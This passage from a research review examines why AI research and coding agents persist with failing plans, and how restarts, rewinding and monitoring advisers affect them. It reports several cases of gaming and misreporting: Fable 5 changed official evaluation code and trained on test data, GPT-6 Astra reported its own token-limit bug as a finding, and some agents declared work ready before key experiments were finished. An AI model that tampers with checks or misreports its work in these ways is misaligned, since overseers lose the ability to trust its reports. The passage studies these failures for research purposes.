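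If those better GSM8K sessions also used supervised fine-tuning, as the agent's default suggests, that strategy could score far above 47.8%. Much of the 17.44 points would then be due to poor execution, which the change of strategy happened to avoid.

Each branch was run only once, so chance also affects the results. On HumanEval, the agent kept using supervised fine-tuning from the same starting point both in the original continuation and after the request to reconsider, yet the two scores ended 20 points apart. On GSM8K, the equivalent pair differed by only 0.2 points, so the gain there is more convincing.

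Even if agents keep a failing plan because they never decide to change it, the reason they don't decide is still unclear. Lim and colleagues mention two possible causes. The agent has already invested time in the plan, and recent logs may fill so much of its context that it doesn't consider strategy. The experiments don't separate these causes from own-answer bias or copying, and an order to change plans would help under nearly all of them.

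The controlled sessions also leave out newer models. In preliminary sessions, Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 either gave very variable results or contaminated the training data, for instance by training on the test. In some sessions, Fable 5 changed the official evaluation code. Its best HumanEval result was 54.3%, compared with an average of 32.0% for Opus 4.6 working alone, but in one AIME session it spent about 72% of the time diagnosing slow training. Leaving these models out kept the scores meaningful, but the mid-session tests therefore provide no direct evidence about them.

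### Search that narrows while scores rise

Other machine-learning agents also narrow their search, often while they are still improving. In *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B on ten past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model. Each session allowed up to ten working solutions. A GPT-5 judge rated how different each solution was from the agent's earlier ones, and its ratings correlated fairly well with those of human annotators (0.73).

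Novelty fell over the session for every agent while performance rose. It also fell for human competitors, but more slowly. Some decline is inevitable, because each new solution has more earlier ones to differ from. If an agent picked at random from ten equally likely approaches, the chance that its $n$th solution used a new one would be

$$\left(\frac{9}{10}\right)^{n-1},$$

which falls from 100% for the first solution to 39% for the tenth.

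Qwen3-32B's reasoning gives clearer evidence of narrowing. Early in a session, about 75% of the classified reasoning considered fundamentally different approaches. By the end, this had fallen to about 25%, and more than half concerned tuning. The harness contributed to this by always building on the highest-scoring solution so far, so the model didn't fully control whether it returned to an abandoned approach.

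Narrowing didn't clearly lower scores, as changes in novelty had almost no correlation with changes in score. Among three search methods tested with Qwen3-32B on three competitions, the one that always built on the best solution scored highest, even though its novelty fell steeply.

Refining a plan did hurt when the agent had settled on an approach with little room to improve. Bhushan and colleagues examined 92 solutions that were very different from human ones but scored poorly. The agents refined 87% of them, with a median gain of zero. In one session, GPT-5 found an unusual way of classifying diseased cassava leaves, then got the same accuracy six times in a row while adjusting it.

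In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern, which they call exploration collapse. An agent might discover in the first hour that a component helped, then spend the rest of the session tuning around it. Their agents had 12 hours and eight GPUs to improve the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks, and Claude Opus 4.6 improved on them by 10.4% on average. Codex, running GPT-5.4, typically launched one long script within the first hour and waited for it to finish. It ran more than a hundred experiments without analysing the results along the way, so it couldn't have responded to bad ones.

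Zhong and colleagues then gave agents instructions for finding ambitious ideas, instructions for managing experiments, and an hourly checklist. The checklist included the question "Am I designing creative experiments, or just tweaking hyperparameters?" Opus's average improvement rose to 20.1%, and Codex's rose from 4.4% to 8.1%.

Zhong and colleagues' agents were asked the question every hour and began with a plan that included ambitious alternatives, which may explain why they improved when requests to reconsider failed in the post-training study. The agents were also told to use their GPUs more efficiently, and nobody tested the checklist alone, so part of the gain may come from running more experiments.

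### When refining is the better bet

Narrowing is sensible as long as refinement still pays. Suppose refining the current approach for the rest of the session would add $r$ points on average, while a new strategy has a probability $p$ of working and would then add $G$ points. If the agent can keep its best model so far, a failed switch costs it only the $r$ points it could have gained by refining. Switching is then better on average when

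$$pG > r.$$

If switching has a 20% chance of gaining 15 points, its expected gain is 3 points, so an agent should switch only if it expects less than that from further tuning. In Lim and colleagues' AIME session, the agent scored zero after five rounds of supervised fine-tuning. It had little reason to expect improvement from a sixth, so switching would have been reasonable even with a small chance of success.

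A bad score can also come from a good plan with a bug in it. In one AIME session with a larger base model, the two models that GLM-5.2 trained solved one and two of the 30 problems. The agent found and corrected a setting that cut answers off at 2,048 tokens, and each model then solved seven. If the agent had switched strategy without finding this setting, answers could still have been cut off.

Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, tested how much pressure it takes to make an agent explore. The agent chose 10,000 of 665,000 examples to train a model that answers questions about images. It had ten attempts per session and saw the trained model's score after each. The table gives the results for Claude Code with Opus 4.7, with three sessions for each kind of guidance. Training on randomly chosen examples gave an average score of 31.9.

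| Guidance | Attempts using a new kind of method | Average of the sessions' best scores | Best session |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 33.7 | 34.0 |
| Optional list of strategies | 43% | 33.8 | 34.0 |
| Optional research papers | 38% | 33.6 | 33.7 |
| Must justify each change with evidence | 34% | 32.9 | 33.3 |
| Must adapt a published method each time | 67% | 34.0 | 34.9 |

When given optional guidance, the agent mentioned more kinds of methods in its plans but mostly kept adjusting how many examples came from each source. Kang and colleagues call this rational in the short run, because small changes build on what has already worked and often bring small gains. When the agent had to cite evidence, it gave better reasons but got lower scores.

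Only the requirement to adapt a published method changed what the agent did most of the time. Under this requirement, 20% of attempts improved on the previous best, compared with 30% without guidance, and the worst session reached only 32.6. But the best session found a method that beat published approaches that used ten times as much data. With three sessions per condition, the higher maximum suggests that forced exploration can help, but is weaker evidence that it usually will.

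### Open-ended research

These agents all had a score to improve. In open-ended research, an agent also has to judge whether its question, method and evidence are any good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers, one on the personas of language models and the other on detecting when the data given to a model for tables has changed. The agent had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The original researchers scored the resulting papers 2 and 1 on a six-point scale.

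The agents failed partly by giving up too soon. They began with reasonable and ambitious hypotheses but rejected them after small tests, often on synthetic or hand-picked data. The persona agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It then decided to argue that no such detector could exist, and didn't look for one again in the remaining 110 hours.

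After that, the agents stuck with their plans for too long. AI reviewers repeatedly criticised the drafts, and a reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They could have started subagents with a clean context to try something else, but rarely did. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

A crowded context is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A software fault restarted the detector agent's session 14 times, and the agent still didn't change direction, although it could read its old plans in the project files after each restart. The task also required a paper and gave no option to report failure, which may have encouraged the agent to present its failed attempts as a negative result.

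Kirgis and colleagues also gave the detector question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent instead moved between hypotheses for most of its budget, began scaling up one candidate late, and ran out of money in just over two days. More exploration didn't produce a better paper, partly because the agent had too little money left to test its idea properly.

The study covered only two questions, and its graders knew that an AI had written the papers, so it can't show how common these failures are. The graders had also answered the same questions with their own methods, which could have made them harsher on other approaches. The researchers disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgment or had become locked into their conclusions.

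An agent can also misread a fault in its own experiment. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tests of models on the everyday work of staff at Epoch AI, a research group. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of its test runs returned no answer, and it reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. GLM-5.2 had faced a similar limit in its AIME session and recognised it as a bug.

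*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI's follow-up in November, tested six models, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas, and preferred their own output to better human work. This isn't direct evidence of persistence after failure, because a model that stops at its first attempt may never have seen evidence that the attempt was failing. But if a model prefers its own work even to a better alternative, showing it that alternative may not make it switch.

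## Restarting the agent or letting another system decide

In the post-training sessions, the agent gave up its failing plan when a human ordered it to. Most agents run without a human watching, so a harness would have to intervene instead. The harness can end a failing run and start again, or use a second model to judge whether the agent should continue.

### How much a failed attempt harms the next one

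Yang's model of retries makes the case for starting again with an empty context. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the error rate per step in a clean context and $\varepsilon_1$ the higher rate after a failed attempt. If a task has $T$ steps and all of them must succeed, the first attempt succeeds with probability $p_0 = (1-\varepsilon_0)^T$ and each later one with probability $p_1 = (1-\varepsilon_1)^T$. The chance of success within $K$ attempts is

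$$P = 1-(1-p_0)(1-p_1)^{K-1}.$$

Suppose a task has ten steps, with an error rate per step of 2% in a clean context and 14.2% in a contaminated one. An attempt then succeeds 81.7% of the time in the clean context and 21.6% in the contaminated one. At least one of three attempts succeeds 99.4% of the time if each starts clean, but only 88.8% if the failures stay in the context.

Yang fitted the model to results from Verdent, a commercial coding agent, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Verdent resolved 76.1% of the issues on its first attempt and 81.2% within three. Three independent attempts, each with a 76.1% success rate, would have resolved 98.6%. The model matches the 81.2% result if later attempts succeed 11.3% of the time. With eight steps per attempt, this means the error rate per step is 7.1 times as high after a failed attempt.

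Yang chose the one unknown number to reproduce the one result, so the close match is not evidence for contamination. Differences in difficulty would explain the result equally well. If Verdent could never resolve 18.8% of the issues and resolved each of the others 93.7% of the time, it would also score 76.1% and 81.2% without any contamination. Yang himself uses task difficulty to explain the results of two other coding agents, USEagent and OpenHands, which started every retry afresh but fell 37 and 35 points short of the score expected if attempts were independent.

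It's also unclear whether Verdent's failed attempts stayed in its context. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* describes the attempts only as consecutive and compares them to developers trying something and rolling it back.

Yang proves that clearing the context before a retry always helps, but the proof assumes that a failed attempt leaves nothing useful behind. Gumaan objects that the harm comes from the wording of the failed call, and that clearing the context also removes the diagnosis.

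### What to keep when the agent restarts

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, tested a fresh context directly. Their study covers 194 runs by GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash on 19 issues from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. For this test, they ran Luna on four issues, each of which it had failed to solve in five earlier attempts.

The ordinary harness ended a run when the agent sent three invalid tool calls in a row. The modified harness discarded the conversation at that point but kept the edited files. It then gave the agent the original issue and a short summary of the file changes. Both versions allowed 60 model calls in total.

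| Outcome of 20 runs | Ordinary harness | Fresh context |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the issue | 1 | 0 |
| Ended after invalid calls | 18 | 0 |
| Ran out of calls or budget | 1 | 20 |
| Average cost | 3.8 cents | 5.9 cents |

The fresh context stopped the invalid calls from ending runs, but the agent used the extra calls without solving anything. A cluttered conversation was therefore probably not the only obstacle. This is a weak test of contamination, though, because Luna could hardly ever solve these issues even from a clean start, and any wrong edits stayed in the files.

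Restarting did help in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). A small monitoring model read the issue and the agent's last eight steps, and raised an alarm when it predicted that the run would fail. The harness then stopped the run and started a new one without the old conversation. It gave the agent the code edits from the stopped run, labelled as unverified, to inspect, apply or ignore. On SWE-bench Verified, this raised Qwen3.6-27B's success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting without the edits raised it only to 66.8%. Restarting with the edits used 44% more tokens than a single run, and restarting without them used 18% more.

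*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) let the agent return to an earlier point of its choice instead of the beginning. The harness restored the files and context from that point, then added a note the agent had written about the failed attempt. Each of the 82 engineering tasks had a hidden checklist, and after every submission the agent learned the first requirement it hadn't met. The table gives GPT-5.4's results with parts of the method removed.

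| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Files and context restored, note added | 87.8% |
| Failed attempt left in the context | 65.9% |
| No note about the failure | 51.2% |
| Files left as they were | 43.9% |

Leaving the failed attempt in the context lowered the score by 22 points, which is better evidence for contamination than Yang's fit. But part of the drop may have occurred because the context described file changes that the harness had already undone. Without the note, the agent did worse than one that never rewound, which supports Gumaan's objection that clearing the context also removes what the agent learned from the failure.

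In one task, GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library for astronomy files and catalogue a set of images, including six deliberately malformed ones. A wrong setting overwrote those six files. The agent that carried on couldn't recreate the originals. The agent that restarted from the beginning got them back but lost its finished repairs each time, and failed in 26 attempts. The agent that rewound to just before the catalogue step kept the repairs and completed the task.

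Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 runs that had failed the same requirement five times in a row and made two copies of each, one that continued and one that could rewind. The researchers asked both to try a different approach. The agent recovered in 8% of cases when it continued and in 30% when it could rewind. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, agents succeeded 83.1% of the time by rewinding, 78.7% by continuing, and 70.8% by doing a full restart with notes from earlier attempts.

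### When a restart costs more than it saves

No monitor is perfect, so a rule that forces restarts will also stop some runs that would have succeeded. With Qwen3.6-27B, these losses nearly cancelled the benefit of a plain restart. The alarms stopped 38.8% of all runs, made up of about 22.8% that would have failed and 16.0% that would have succeeded. A plain restart rescued a fifth of the stopped runs that would have failed, a gain of 4.6 percentage points, but lost more than a quarter of those that would have succeeded, a loss of 4.4 points. When the agent could reuse its edits, restarting gained 6.6 points and lost only 1.4.

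As with a model's review of its own answers, an intervention helps only if it rescues more failures than it spoils successes. Let $f$ be the share of runs that would fail without it, $r$ the share of those that it rescues, and $d$ the share of the other runs that it spoils. The success rate then rises only when

$$f>\frac{d}{r+d}.$$

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) estimated these quantities for a harness that undid the agent's last action or added a warning whenever a monitor predicted failure. With Qwen-3-8B on simulated household tasks, intervening rescued about 12% of the runs that would have failed and spoiled 56% of those that would have succeeded. At those rates, intervening raises the success rate only if the agent would otherwise fail more than 82% of the time. The agent failed on about 89% of the pilot tasks, which implies a gain of 4.5 percentage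 points. The largest gain in the full test was 2.8 points. If an agent with the same rates failed only half the time, intervening would lower its success rate by 22 points.

Given a failing run and a successful one, the monitor rated the failing run as more likely to fail 94% of the time. But on questions that require several facts, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 64.0% to 38.5% even under the least harmful version of the intervention. GLM-4.7's success rate did not fall under the best version. The difference came mainly from how well each agent coped with an interruption.

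This is why Jain and Vedam argue for judging a monitor by the value of its decisions instead of its accuracy. Imagine an agent that succeeds half the time and a monitor that flags 90% of the failing runs and 10% of the successful ones. If a restarted run succeeds with probability $p$, the change in success rate is

$$0.5\times0.9\,p-0.5\times0.1\,(1-p)=0.5p-0.05.$$

The monitor is 90% accurate regardless of $p$, the chance that a restarted run succeeds. Using it loses 5 points if restarted runs never succeed and gains 35 if they succeed 80% of the time. Because $p$ is lower when less budget is left, a late alarm helps less.

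A simpler rule is to restart every run that hasn't succeeded by a fixed point. Jain and Vedam estimated its effect by recombining recorded runs, with a total budget of 30 calls. Restarting after 16 calls raised Luna's success rate from 82.9% to 85.1%, but the whole gain came from one failed run on one issue. The same rule cut DeepSeek's success rate from 68.6% to 26.3%, because many of its successes came after the sixteenth call.

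The gain for Luna didn't carry over to 12 further issues. Luna solved seven of them within 15 calls every time, so the rule never applied to those. On the five hardest issues, it succeeded in one of 25 runs, at call 23, and a restart after 16 calls would have prevented that success.

Jain and Vedam then compared continuing with restarting for each issue at six points in the runs. None of the 103 comparisons where a run was still in progress had enough data to show which was better by their strict statistical standard. They had only five runs per issue and model, so this doesn't mean the two choices were equally good.

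### Good judgment and poor advice

A second model can advise the agent without stopping it. *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (Vats, 2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1. The adviser was Jev 1.13, a small, cheap model that chooses from a fixed list of options and gives a probability for each.

The harness consulted Jev after two failed commands in a row, after a repeated command or output, and every ten steps. Jev could choose to continue, investigate, recover or abandon. When the agent tried to finish, Jev could either accept this or have it verify its work. Choosing to investigate, recover or verify added a standard message to the context, with no task-specific help. Abandoning ended the run.

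Vats compared Jev, as the adviser, with four alternatives: no adviser, fixed rules, Claude Haiku 5.5, and an adviser that chose at random using the frequencies of Jev's choices in earlier runs. Each of the five versions ran three times on each of 21 tasks, for a total of 315 runs.

| Adviser | Tasks passed | Cost compared with no adviser | Requests to verify, per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – | – |
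| Fixed rules | 73.0% | +24% | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 76.2% | +47% | 1.30 |
| Jev 1.13 | 73.0% | +19% | 0.51 |
| Random choices | 71.4% | −2% | 0.33 |

The differences in success are too small to interpret with 21 tasks. The increase in cost is clearer, since runs with Jev's advice cost more on 15 of the 21 tasks. The increase came from extra steps the agent took, as Jev's own fees were negligible.

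To test whether the advice reflected poor judgment, Vats had the advisers assess recorded moments from runs without an adviser. When the agent was about to finish, Jev was better than the other advisers at telling successful runs from failed ones. Given one of each, it rated the successful run higher 78% of the time. But on average it gave the work only a 50% chance of being complete, when 87% of those runs passed.

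Jev would therefore have flagged 29 of 53 cases for verification, and the work was already correct in 23 of those 29. A lower threshold would reduce the number of unnecessary checks, but Jev's flags still wouldn't be reliable evidence of failure.

Verification also came too late for most failed runs. Without an adviser, 10 of the agent's 17 failed runs reached a time or cost limit before the agent asked to finish. Abandoning such runs early would have saved money, but no adviser ever chose to. On one task, all 15 runs continued until they hit a limit.

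Because the random adviser was cheap, Vats concludes that Jev's choices raised the cost, not the interruptions themselves. But the random adviser also asked for verification less often. Testing a random adviser that asked as often as Jev would show whether the timing of the requests mattered or only their number.

More specific advice doesn't always help either. Wang and colleagues tested a method in which Claude Sonnet 4 identified a coding agent's mistakes and told it how to correct them. This raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate by 4.2 percentage points but lowered the stronger Qwen3.6-27B's by 3.2.

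### Giving up too early and failing to stop

Some agents already give up too easily, and pressure to switch could make this worse. In *AGON*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe an automated research system that they used in more than ten scientific fields. Its agents sometimes rejected an idea as infeasible after one negative result, although a bug in the first experiment was a more likely explanation. After several failures, the system once stopped to wait for a human decision that it didn't need, and lost a night of computing time. It also declared projects ready to write up before the key experiments were finished.

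The same report describes agents that kept training with the same method and settings until a human ordered them to explore. These accounts are anecdotes and include no rates, so they can't show which fault is more common. Sun and colleagues are also inconsistent about the remedy for giving up too early. They list it as a fault that a review loop can fix, but elsewhere as one that no agent in the system can detect.

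Giving up is the right decision when a task is impossible. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) gave models 50 planning tasks, ten of which had no solution. In one, the only truck in the destination city was missing. The models recognised that the task was impossible in 32 of the 360 episodes with unsolvable tasks, or 8.9%. They wrongly called a task impossible in 1 of the 1,440 episodes with solvable tasks.

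This is weaker evidence of persistence than it seems. In 240 of the 360 episodes, the model only had to write a plan and received no feedback that it was failing. In the other 120, it acted step by step, but about nine in ten of its failed episodes ended with an illegal action, which stopped the episode at once. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which are all older and weren't trained in long reasoning.

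In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5, a newer model, command-line tasks that they had made impossible, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The model identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 tasks but stopped correctly in only 26. To stop correctly, it had to declare that it was abandoning the task, give the right reason and not invent a result. Some of the gap may therefore come from tasks where it stopped working but didn't report this in the required way.

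Chen and colleagues then ran an automatic search for prompts and control rules that would make the agent stop when it should. On the command-line tasks used for the search, correct stopping rose from 45.3% to 93.8%. In a separate search on retail customer-service tasks, the improvement didn't carry over to new cases. With the selected prompts and rules, the agent stopped correctly on 8 of 32 new impossible tasks, the same as before, and its successes on solvable tasks fell from 19 of 32 to 9.

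When the search also rewarded completing solvable tasks, the resulting retail harness solved 19 of the 32 solvable tasks and stopped correctly on 10 of the 32 impossible ones. Each task had only one run, so the rise from 8 to 10 correct stops could easily be chance.
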